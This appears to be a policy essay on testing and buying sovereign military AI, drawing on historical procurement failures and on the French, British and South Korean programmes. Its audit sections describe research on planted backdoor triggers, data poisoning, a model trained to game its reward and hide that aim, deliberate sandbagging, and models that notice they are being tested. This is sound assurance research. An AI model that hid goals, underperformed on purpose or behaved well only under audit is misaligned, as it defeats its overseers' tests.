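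Buying from a neutral country did not protect these governments. Making the machines at home would have kept the CIA out of the factory, but a state also needs cryptographers good enough to design a secure cipher. Germany built its own Enigma machines, but Polish and British codebreakers still read the messages. Buyers of AI models face a similar difficulty in finding hidden triggers, because ordinary test inputs are unlikely to set one off.

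### The Gripen crashes

Sweden's Gripen fighter better illustrates the value of control over a design. Saab made the aircraft aerodynamically unstable so that it could turn quickly, and a computer must constantly adjust its control surfaces to keep it flying. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype began to pitch up and down and crashed while coming in to land on its sixth flight. On 8 August 1993, the same test pilot, Lars Rådeström, lost control of another Gripen during a display over Stockholm and ejected. The aircraft fell on an island close to large crowds, but nobody died.

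In both crashes the pilot's corrections and the computer's responses got out of step. One cause is the limited speed of the machinery that moves the control surfaces. If the pilot and computer together command a surface to swing 15 degrees each way once a second, its speed must peak at about 94 degrees a second (2π × 15). If the machinery can move it at only 50 degrees a second, the surface will run about 0.09 seconds late. With swings of 25 degrees each way, the delay grows to about 0.17 seconds. The aircraft seems slow to respond, so the pilot moves the stick further, which makes the delay longer. Eventually a correction takes effect when the aircraft has already started to move the other way.

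Saab had the flight recordings, the control software and the engineers who had written it. After the first crash, it revised the software, tried the changes on an American research aircraft that could imitate the Gripen's handling, and resumed flight tests about 15 months later. After the second crash, its engineers developed software that reduced the delay when a control surface reached its top speed. The Swedish procurement agency could follow this work closely because it had been involved in the aircraft's development from the start.

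Sweden's advantage was that it could decide how urgent it was to fix the crashing aircraft and check whether the repair worked, without depending on another country's priorities. A foreign manufacturer would also have wanted to fix the aircraft. The Americans, whose YF-22 prototype crashed in a similar way in 1992, had plenty of expertise in the problem, and Saab used some of it.

However, the same access had not prevented the second crash. Swedish investigators found that Saab and the procurement agency knew that large, rapid stick movements could make the aircraft unstable. Both had considered this so unlikely that they did not properly warn the pilots.

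### The warnings about the Chinook Mk2

Britain had better access to the software of the Chinook Mk2 than to the Mk3's, but made poor use of it. In 1993 the ministry hired EDS-Scicon to examine the Mk2's engine-control software. The contractor found 485 anomalies in less than a fifth of the code and gave up because there were so many, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. One anomaly was a possible flaw in the system's central processor. The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down called the software "unacceptable".

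The ministry put the helicopter into service anyway, relying on advice from the manufacturers. Collins points out in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate* that it did so without the approval of its own airworthiness assessors. In June 1994 a Chinook Mk2 crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Nobody has established that the software caused the crash. An official review in 2011 cleared the two pilots of gross negligence but did not determine the cause.

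The number of anomalies does not show how dangerous the software was, because an anomaly can be anything from a mistake in a document to a fault that stops an engine. That uncertainty was a reason to finish the analysis. The Public Accounts Committee was surprised that the ministry had paid for independent advice and then ignored it. The Chinook Mk2 advisers had checked and reported their findings but had no power to ground the helicopter, whereas Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser had not checked properly.

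Although the helicopter was imported, the ministry still got experts to examine its code. The ministry flew the Mk2 despite unfavourable evidence and later grounded the Mk3 for lack of evidence. A buyer's willingness to act on what it finds can matter as much as whether the supplier is foreign.

### Faults found by other users

An importer may also benefit from other countries' experience. If a fault appears on average once in every 100,000 flying hours, a national fleet of 20 aircraft flying 250 hours a year each has about a 5 per cent chance of encountering it in a given year. If 1,000 aircraft of the same type fly that much around the world, the chance that at least one will encounter it is 92 per cent. The small air force can then learn about the fault from another country's aircraft if someone shares the information.

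During the Gulf War in 1991, Israel found a serious fault in the Patriot air-defence system it had recently imported from the United States. On 11 February it told the US Army that the system's radar became less accurate after eight hours of continuous use. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly in binary, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every count. This shifted the area where the radar searched for an incoming missile by 55 metres after eight hours and by almost 700 metres after 100 hours.

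The US Army had the source code and could call on the engineers, but had assumed that nobody would leave a Patriot running for so long. Programmers corrected the software within days, but the new version reached Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, the day after a Patriot battery there failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that the Army had warned users about very long running times, but had not said how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in a minute or two.

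Users of the American F-35 fighter have a more formal arrangement, in which a joint programme office serves them all. After an F-35 crashed in South Carolina in September 2018, the United States and its partners paused flights to inspect a fuel tube in every aircraft's engine. Britain then had fewer than 20 F-35s, and could check them for the fault without having lost one itself.

Reports from other users are most valuable if the buyer has the same version and uses it in a similar way. The Mk3's unique cockpit removed much of this advantage. Britain now takes other countries' safety records into account if the aircraft's systems are already certified and the foreign regulator can demonstrate its competence. The safety case must still cover any differences in how and where British forces will use the aircraft, according to HM Treasury.

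The buyer also has to see the evidence. Austria bought the Eurofighter without flight trials of its own. In July 2003 its defence minister, Günther Platter, said that documentation from the countries operating the aircraft covered every situation. At a later committee session he did not repeat that claim, but he maintained that other forces had tested the aircraft carefully, so Austria could do without its own trials. Austria's audit court had already reported finding no evidence of such tests, according to an Austrian Parliament document critical of the purchase. The Eurofighter was only just entering service in 2003, so other air forces had little experience to share. If every customer assumes that another has tested a system, many countries may buy it after very few tests.

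Other users are least likely to help a buyer find a fault that somebody has deliberately hidden. Crypto's customers could have shared their experience for years without noticing a fault, because the rigged machines encrypted and decrypted their messages correctly.

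## What must be shown about the behaviour of a military AI model

An army that buys an AI model has to look for hidden faults as well as ordinary ones, and what counts as a fault depends on the model's job. The drone-footage model, for example, must find nine in ten armoured vehicles. A language model for a brigade's staff drafts plans for matters such as which roads to use and how much fuel to send, and officers correct its drafts before anyone acts on them.

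### Five properties to test

| What testers must show | Drone-footage model | Planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the conditions of use | It finds vehicles in the snow, dust and poor light that the army expects | Its fuel and timing figures are right for the army's own vehicles and roads |
| Resistance to deception | Nets, decoys and painted patterns do not defeat it | Instructions planted in captured documents do not change its plans |
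| Obedience to limits | It reports no targets outside the area the commander has set | Its drafts contain no intelligence that the reader is not cleared to see |
| Honest reporting of uncertainty | About 80 per cent of the objects it labels "80 per cent certain" are vehicles | It marks guesses as guesses |
| Stability after updates | A new version still finds what the old one found | A new version still keeps to the old limits |

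A good score on the developer's own images can be misleading. The European Defence Agency warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated data sets, away from the larger systems the models will be part of. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical measures may not match performance in operations. Suppose the drone-footage model recognises 95 per cent of vehicles and mislabels only 1 per cent of other objects. If one object in 1,000 is a vehicle, the model will raise more than ten false alarms for every vehicle it finds. Its operator may soon stop looking at the alerts, even though the model classifies 99 per cent of objects correctly.

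To check whether the model's stated certainty is accurate, testers can collect every object that it labelled a vehicle with 90 per cent certainty and count how many were vehicles. If only 350 out of 500 were, the label should have been 70 per cent, and an operator who trusted it would have checked too few of them. The planning model is harder to test because it may state a bridge's load limit in the same confident wording whether it found the figure in an engineer's report or made it up. Testers can ask it about bridges that do not exist and count how often it gives a figure anyway. They also need to observe whether users rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, calls this calibrated trust and includes it among the things to test.

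Ordinary software can enforce some limits from outside the model. If a filter stops the planning model from receiving any file the reader is not cleared to see, testers can check the filter by conventional means and no longer need to show that the model itself keeps secrets. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), Britain's military flight safety regulator, warns that AI can create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without protection in the surrounding design. But a filter can only enforce limits that somebody can write down as a simple rule, so it can't judge whether a plan takes enough care to protect civilians.

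### How many trials are enough?

Testers can measure ordinary accuracy with a fairly small sample. If the drone-footage model finds 372 of 400 vehicles, or 93 per cent, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so testers can be fairly confident that it meets the 90 per cent requirement. They need about 400 vehicles for each condition that matters, though, because a good score in sand is little evidence of how well the model will work in snow.

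Rare failures need many more trials. Suppose the planning model may reveal protected intelligence in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts. Testers can reuse the calculation for helicopter displays, counting drafts instead of flying hours. If n independent drafts contain no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, p, comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Testers need about 3,000 drafts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they allow for one failure, they need about 4,740 drafts.

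Somebody also has to read the drafts, and at ten minutes each, 3,000 drafts take 500 hours. Testers could use another model to check the drafts, but its mistakes would weaken the result. If it misses a fifth of the leaks, testers can only conclude from 3,000 apparently clean drafts that the leak rate is below about 1 in 800.

The rule applies only if the trials are independent, and video frames usually aren't. Suppose 3,000 frames come from 30 flights, 100 from each. If the correlation between results within a flight is 0.5, statisticians would divide the number of frames by 50.5 (1 + 99 × 0.5). The 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. A developer who reports thousands of successful frames may have tested the model on very few separate occasions.

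Hidden triggers are much harder to find this way. A hidden trigger is a rare input that makes a model behave in a way ordinary testing does not show, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof. If it appears in 1 input in 100,000, the chance that 3,000 trials all miss it is

(1 − 0.00001)^3000 ≈ 0.97

If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs, testers would need about 300,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it once. A saboteur could choose a far rarer trigger, such as five words picked at random from a list of 10,000. There are 10^20 such sequences, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to test them all. Testers may need fewer trials if phrases similar to the trigger have the same effect, but they can't rely on that.

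A commander also learns little about this danger from an average failure rate. A fault that affects 1 input in 100,000 may do little harm if it occurs at random, but an enemy who knows what triggers it can set it off on the day of an attack.

### What testers can find with each level of access

Testers with query-only access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. This is enough to measure accuracy, try out decoys and planted instructions, and compare the model's stated confidence with its results. But a supplier that hosts the model can change it after the test, so testing does not establish that soldiers will use the same model. The supplier may also see the test questions, which makes them less useful for testing later versions.

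If testers have the weights, they can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and check that the army receives the same one. They can also run the model as often as they like on their own computers, and calculate which small changes to an image would do the most damage. Consider a simplified model that multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "vehicle". Suppose a typical weight is 0.001 in size, and the tester changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by

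1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. A model can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail against an enemy who has calculated the right pattern. Real models are more complicated, but they often respond to very small changes in a similar way.

A model's weights are much harder to interpret than source code. Testers can measure activity inside a model and look for patterns that accompany deception, but they cannot learn what the model will do by reading its billions of weights. The Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people understand, so it relies heavily on testing.

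Testers can use the training data and records to check whether the developer trained the model on the test images, which would inflate its score. They can also check whether the data included vehicles in snow and who labelled the pictures. Planted material is harder to find because a saboteur may need very little of it. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtler effect might take more documents.

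The developers' staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why they abandoned a test or which fault they patched just before delivery. The ministry should arrange access to both staff and records before it signs the contract, because evidence requested after delivery may not suit the analysis the buyer needs, as with the Chinook Mk3's software. A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose base model may also know little about how that model was originally trained.

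The Pentagon wants its testers to have much of this access. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing military AI, requires programme managers to give operational testers the training data and technical specifications. Testers also help write contracts that secure access to the trained weights, the developer's computing environment and details of the training method.

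### Audits for hidden behaviour

In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that compared auditors with different levels of access. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to hide this aim when asked about it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded chocolate. Four teams that did not know the aim had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed.

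This supports giving testers more access, but one team's failure is weak evidence that the task was impossible without that access. The other three teams also had a strong clue that a saboteur would try not to leave, because the training data included documents about the supposed flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported less encouraging results in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly in certain tests, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Some of the models imitated a weaker model so well that questioning them did not help. Examining the models' internal workings was more promising, but sometimes picked up irrelevant behaviour. The researchers could restore a model's full performance by training it further on a single correct example. But this sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did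 not prove that a model had been holding back.

Access to the weights does not guarantee a better audit. *AuditBench*, released in 2026, is a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent built to investigate the models did best with tools that generated varied questions to ask them. Tools that examined the models' internal activity sometimes helped, but less.

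Microsoft researchers had more success with a narrower problem. In February 2026 they described a scanner that uses a model's weights to look for hidden triggers. It first gets the model to repeat fragments of text memorised in training, which may include the trigger, then checks which fragments cause suspicious changes inside the model. The scanner works best if the trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that made the planning model choose a different, slightly worse road each time would be harder to catch.

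In all these studies the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could check whether the auditors were right. Nobody can check an audit this way when it is unknown whether the model contains a trigger. Recent models also often detect signs that they are being tested, so good behaviour in an audit may not continue in operations. A clean audit should raise a ministry's confidence somewhat, particularly if the auditors have found similar faults in other models, but it can't rule out sabotage.

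### What the official rules require

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. Each project team must define the range of conditions in which the model will work, set performance targets for those conditions, and test the model throughout the range, including at its edges. The team must also show that the model behaves safely on inputs from outside that range.

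After an update, the team must test both old and new behaviour, because a model can lose one skill while learning another. Someone must also monitor the model in service. If it supports risky decisions, an expert should check its outputs. The directive accepts that the evidence will never be good enough for some uses, and the ministry must not adopt AI for those.

JSP 936 leaves each project to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Where AI replaces people, the project may argue that the AI is no more dangerous than the people were. If staff officers make a serious error in 1 plan in 200, about 600 drafts from the planning model without such an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. But the ministry first needs to know how often its officers make serious errors, which it may never have measured.

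The ministry may also struggle to carry out its own rules. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 people from government and industry. Interviewees described AI assurance in British defence as "nascent" and "not mature", and the study found shortages of technical staff and secure computing. One person said that colleagues saw assurance as standing still while others ran towards delivery. These 15 interviews are useful evidence of attitudes, but they cannot show how well the ministry tests any particular model.

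American rules are more detailed about data. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. That set should include unfamiliar examples as well as ones that resemble the training data. Other tests must include attempts to poison the training data or deceive the model. Testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do and can react when it does something unexpected.

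These rules suit the drone-footage model, which learns from labelled examples. However, the manual excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the planning model. It also excludes models that learn by trial and error. These exclusions left the Pentagon without detailed operational test procedures for the kind of model whose behaviour is hardest to define. The test office said it would update the manual when testing methods for the excluded systems matured.

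Other guidance covers some of this gap. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends organising evidence around explicit claims, from before a system enters service until it leaves. For the planning model, one claim might be that planted instructions change fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts. Test results and a record of the attacks testers tried would support it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on an October memo about President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. Truthfulness matters for the planning model, but political neutrality does not ensure that its fuel figures are correct.

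The office responsible for operational tests has recovered some of the posts it lost in 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a briefing from Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173, leaving about four per post, compared with three before the cuts. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons.

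The Pentagon's responsible AI team is also understaffed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the team had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April.

Outsiders can now check less of the evidence. By August 2026 the test office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, since a list of the images that fool a model would help an enemy. But removing every report also withholds harmless information, such as whether the office thought a programme's tests were adequate.

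Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, examine how states are trying to buy military AI faster. They conclude that governments need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and that it is still hard to establish how states apply their responsible AI principles when buying military AI. They recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods. This would help with the main weakness in JSP 936, as long as the rates differed by use, because a rate that is tolerable for a draft fuel plan could be disastrous for a target list.

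### How a model differs from a transmission

Durability tests like the one for the K2 tank's transmission work because machines usually wear out gradually. Mechanics can listen for unusual noises and look for metal in the oil. Engineers can also predict how a structure will perform in conditions they have not tested, since a bridge that carries 60 tonnes should carry 50. A model's weights do not wear out, but testers cannot predict its outputs in this way. A model that recognises a tank at 1,000 metres and at 2,000 may miss it at 1,500, or after the crew ties a branch to the turret.

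Two transmissions from the same factory can fail at different times, while a model with its random choices switched off will usually repeat its answer to the same input. Goussac and Boulanin therefore overstate the difference between conventional hardware and AI when they describe the hardware as deterministic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same result. Engineers understand much better why a transmission fails than why a model does, so they know better which untested conditions are likely to be dangerous.

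Every copy of a model also has the same faults. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of a mechanical failure during an attack. The commander should expect to lose about ten, and will very rarely lose more than 20. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has camouflage that defeats the model all the drones use. The average loss is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. Vehicles can share a design fault too, though wear usually exposes it at different times. An army could reduce this risk by using two different models, but it would have to test both, and they might still share a weakness if their developers used similar data.

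Copying also helps testers. They can examine the exact weights the army will use and run thousands of trials at once on recorded inputs, whereas South Korea needed months to put one transmission through its durability test. If a new version of a model goes wrong, the army can return to the old one much faster than it could replace the transmissions in a fleet of tanks.

However, evidence about a model's behaviour may no longer apply after an update. Even retraining on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently. Compressing a model to fit a drone's small computer can also change its behaviour, so engineers need to test the compressed version. If the supplier updates the planning model every month and testers want 3,000 fresh drafts each time, they will have to check 36,000 drafts a year.

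They can save some of this work by giving the old and new versions the same inputs and reading only the drafts that differ in substance. If 40 of 3,000 drafts differ, an officer can check them in about a day, but the comparison will not reveal mistakes that both versions make. A supplier that hosts the model may update it without telling the ministry, so the contract should let the ministry keep the tested version until it has checked the new one.

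## Sovereign military AI programmes and how they are tested

A ministry that runs its planning model on its own computers decides when to replace the tested version. France, Britain and Germany want more of this control over military AI and are turning mainly to domestic firms to get it, but all three still depend on other countries for some parts.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system has at least six components that can be domestic or foreign. Chips do the calculations, and a data centre or a smaller server in the field houses them. A base model supplies general abilities, and adaptation data, such as old operation orders or labelled drone footage, fit it to military work. Surrounding software connects the model to maps, databases and users, and limits what the model can access. The sixth component is testing.

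Foreign chips expose a state to an embargo, but they hardly affect its ability to test a model, because the same weights give nearly the same answers on any suitable chip. Foreign hosting is a bigger problem for testers, since the host can change the model after the test. A foreign base model may have faults from training that the state did not observe. Testing is the easiest component to make domestic, because a state can employ its own testers wherever the other components come from.

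*France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that France fully controls the operation of its defence ministry's classified supercomputer at Suresnes, near Paris, and that the French company Orange manages the software. But the American company Hewlett-Packard designed the machine, and it runs on Nvidia chips.

*Doctrine militaire et transformation des conflits*, a report from the French business school EGE, recommends that France keep an up-to-date dependence score for each programme. The scores would be more useful if France published one for each component. A programme with foreign chips and French testers could get the same total as one with French chips and foreign testers, though their weaknesses are very different.

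The table lists the public information on five programmes. The South Korean one is a civilian contest, but it led to a useful dispute about what counts as domestic.

| Programme | Chips | Hosting | Base model | Adaptation data | Surrounding software | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia, French command system | Unclear | French military servers | Mistral AI takes part, but the model is unclear | Unclear | Mostly French, with a Danish firm competing | French and NATO exercises |
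| Sovereign Harness, British military software | Unclear | Unclear | Interchangeable, from many suppliers | Unclear | British | Unclear |
| Doubleword, British government AI service | Unclear | British | Open-weight, origin unclear | Unclear | British | Unclear |
| German command tool | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Most candidates are German | German military |
| South Korean national models | American | South Korean | South Korean, as the rules require | Unclear | South Korean | South Korean government |

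### What counts as a domestic model

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to develop national AI models. Its rules excluded retrained foreign models. On 1 January 2026 the head of the start-up Sionic AI alleged that a model by one of the teams, Upstage, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu, citing a similarity score of about 0.99 between some of the weights in the two models.

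This score, the cosine similarity, is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional to each other. It is close to 0 for unrelated lists that vary around zero. However, the weights in question rescale signals inside the model, and they typically start at 1 and stay near it. If two unrelated lists both average 1 and vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, their expected similarity is about

1 / (1 + σ²) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

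The score was therefore no evidence of copying. Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session the next day, and its accuser apologised.

Another team, Naver Cloud, had used foreign weights, from Alibaba's Qwen, for its model's image encoder, which turns pictures into a form a language model can process. Naver acknowledged this but argued that it had developed the core of the system itself. On 15 January the ministry ruled that the model failed the independence requirement and eliminated Naver. It also eliminated NC AI, which had scored too low, and kept Upstage, LG and SK Telecom. SK Telecom had faced a complaint that the code for running its model resembled code from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It replied that this code had nothing to do with how it had trained the model's weights.

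Critics complained that the rules had been vague about individual components. The K2 tank's transmission had caused a similar argument because the procurement agency had not defined what counted as a defect before the test. But the line the ministry drew in January makes sense for assurance, since a hidden trigger could be in an encoder's weights, where it is much harder to spot than in code. That risk would matter to an army whose drone-footage model used a foreign encoder.

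The ruling established where the weights came from, not whether they work. A Korean encoder might recognise fewer vehicles than Alibaba's. Still, it is encouraging that the main disputes took only about two weeks to settle. Outsiders could compare the weights because the companies had released them.

India has had similar trouble with hardware. In February 2025 it cancelled orders for 400 army logistics drones because of concerns about Chinese components in supposedly Indian products.

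### France's AI agency and Mistral AI

France created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024. Its head, Bertrand Rondepierre, defines sovereignty in AI as "mastering the technologies" in an interview with the defence ministry (Ministère des Armées, *Bertrand Rondepierre*). This standard is looser than making every component in France, and is consistent with the agency's use of an American-designed supercomputer. AMIAD works on AI in weapons and sensors, for operations and intelligence, and for administration, according to AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*.

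The agency builds some systems itself. One is DEMAIA, which detects military vehicles for crews of the French army's Scorpion armoured vehicles, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. DEMAIA does much the same job as the drone-footage model, so the army needs to know how many vehicles it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Neither figure seems to be public.

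AMIAD also has to speed up purchases. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, which lets France use exceptional buying procedures that European law allows. The declaration applies to AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force. Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) quotes her as expecting some purchases to take weeks instead of months, and names AMIAD as responsible for carrying out the decision.

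A ministry that buys a model within weeks has little time to test it, but testing is still possible. The 3,000 drafts needed to test the planning model take 500 hours to read, so five officers could finish in two and a half weeks. The ministry would have to choose the officers, write the questions and set the pass mark before the purchase began.

Deciding who should do the testing is more difficult. An agency that develops and buys AI under time pressure is badly placed to test it independently. AMIAD shares a site at Bruz, in Brittany, with DGA Maîtrise de l'information, a technical centre of the French procurement agency, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*. The centre has the expertise to check AMIAD's work and does not report to it. But the procurement agency runs most French weapons programmes, so the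 centre would be less independent of procurement as a whole than of AMIAD. The ministry has not made clear whether AMIAD or the centre makes the final decision on a test.

France's main supplier of language models is Mistral AI, a Paris company. In March 2025 the Ministère des Armées announced a partnership to conduct joint research, including on robotics and models small enough to run on military equipment, and to adapt some of Mistral's products for the armed forces. A three-year framework agreement followed in December. Thierry (2026) reports in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that the ministry is using Mistral's technology to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and help control Pendragon, a planned robot unit that will eventually have 75 drones and ground vehicles.

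Using AI to draft contracts requires very different evidence from using it to control robots. A lawyer can correct a bad clause before anyone signs the contract, but a robot may act before anyone notices its mistake. The ministry should therefore give little weight to a good record in drafting contracts when it decides whether Pendragon is safe.

Mistral's location should help testers, because French officials can visit its engineers without asking another government. According to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*, the company also releases model weights under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them, though it keeps some models closed. It is not publicly known whether the agreement gives the ministry a right to see training records or to question staff about faults. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision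 making* praises the deal but warns that it needs strict evaluation and human checks, and notes that its value is undisclosed.

Even Mistral is partly foreign-owned. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, and its other investors include American funds. France has traditionally judged a defence firm's nationality by its owners, but Mistral would be hard to replace because it has no French rival of comparable standing.

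### Berthier and Arcadia

The French army has its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reports that it summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps draft possible courses of action, while commanders make the decisions. It is unclear whether the army trained Berthier from scratch or adapted an existing base model. If it adapted one, it might know little about how that model was originally trained.

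Berthier does nearly the same work as the planning model. The army could publish how often Berthier's drafts contain serious errors without revealing any plans, but it has not done so, though it may have good figures that it keeps private. The officers who check the drafts are a safeguard only to the extent that they catch mistakes. Testers can measure this by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the officers find.

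Arcadia is a larger system that will bring together data and AI analysis for commanders. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, called it France's "response to Maven", the command system that NATO buys from Palantir. The army has developed it with Mistral, Thales, Airbus and Safran's AI subsidiary. Each command post will connect to servers in the field, so that if the enemy destroys some or cuts their links, the rest can keep working.

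This design requires some extra tests. A post that loses its connection for two days will miss any update to the model, and its picture of the battle will go out of date. Testers should check whether the system warns the commander about both problems. They also need to check what happens when the connection returns and two posts have different records of the same enemy unit.

By June 2026 the army had used Arcadia in the exercises Dacian Fall, in Romania, and Orion 26, in France. *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026) reports that the army then took the system to CWIX, a NATO event in Poland that brought together more than 3,500 specialists from 41 countries. CWIX mainly tests whether different countries' systems can exchange data. If Arcadia sends a Polish headquarters a report of a tank at a crossroads, the exercise can establish whether the report arrived in the right place and format, but not whether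 the tank was there.

No accuracy figures or pass marks from these trials appear to be public, so nobody outside the ministry can tell from public evidence whether Arcadia works well. The missing figures are not evidence that the trials were poor. An army has reason to hide how its command system performs, and a prototype more than a year from service does not need to meet its final standard.

In an amendment to a defence bill, the Socialist MPs Benbrahim, Bellay and colleagues say that, according to feedback from the Orion exercise, nobody had recovered operational data from autonomous systems. They want rules for collecting data from drones, radars and other sensors to train defence algorithms. The same data would be at least as useful for testing, because an army could replay an exercise through each new version of a model instead of sending the soldiers out again.

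According to Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026), France showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September and does not expect to put it into service before the end of 2027. The contracts are still open. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) reports that Thales built a contender in five months and plans to bid for every layer of the system. Its rivals include the French firm ChapsVision and Denmark's Systematic, and the same article describes the armed forces as keen to open up the competition.

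Justel wants to avoid giving one manufacturer the whole system and all the data. If different firms supply the layers and each layer can connect to the rest, the ministry can reject a bad component without abandoning Arcadia. The ministry would lose much of this benefit if Thales won all the work. But when the work is split, firms may blame each other for faults, so somebody in the ministry has to be responsible for testing the layers together.

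The political case for Arcadia could make it hard to reject as a whole. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports that the chief of the defence staff has said France can rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data. Ministers who have told the public that an American system is unacceptable will find it awkward to buy one if Arcadia does badly.

France also tried to get European money for Arcadia and failed. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project was considered too French for the time being, although Justel says several European countries are interested. Foreign partners would have shared the cost of testing, and their officers would have tried the system on different roads, in different languages and with different command practices.

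French industry wants the army to adopt AI faster. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire* describes a June 2026 report by a trade association whose working group included Safran, Thales and MBDA. The report calls the operational deployment of AI critical but acknowledges that generative AI can invent facts. The companies have a commercial interest in this view, but they have a point about delay, because an army discovers some faults only by using a system.

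It can do that at lower risk in an office. The ministry's own staff built GenIAl, a platform for translation, summaries and other routine work. The ministry has opened it to all its civilian and military employees (Ministère des Armées, 2025), and RSIS puts the number of users at more than 100,000. If one user in a hundred reported a clear mistake each month, the ministry would have 12,000 examples a year to use in testing.

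### Britain's interchangeable models

On 2 December 2026 Britain announced the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer for British AI companies. The larger contract pays Arondite £3.1 million for Sovereign Harness, software that will let the armed forces switch between AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Sovereign Harness extends Arondite's Cobalt platform, which the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use.

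The ministry needs a replacement before it can reject a faulty model, and Sovereign Harness could provide one. If the harness works as promised, the ministry could reject a model and switch to another the same day. That would make it easier to be strict with any supplier, British or foreign.

However, the replacement also needs testing, and a model that works well with one set of software may behave differently with another. If the ministry skips the tests, soldiers will sometimes switch from a model with known faults to one whose faults have not been identified. Five models and four uses make 20 combinations. Checking 3,000 drafts for each combination, at ten minutes a draft, would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. The ministry could reduce this to 4,000 hours by approving one main model and one reserve for each use.

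The other contract, which is not specifically military, gives Doubleword £2 million over 18 months to provide the government with leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. The ministry would know exactly which weights it was running, and nobody abroad could switch them off. Doubleword also aims to halve the cost of running models, which would make large tests cheaper. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the government may control the data centre while knowing little about how the developer trained the model.

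The Cabinet Office says companies in the scheme will test their products in real-world settings and do all their development in the UK. Its announcement does not give a standard that either product must meet or name an independent tester, though the contracts may do both.

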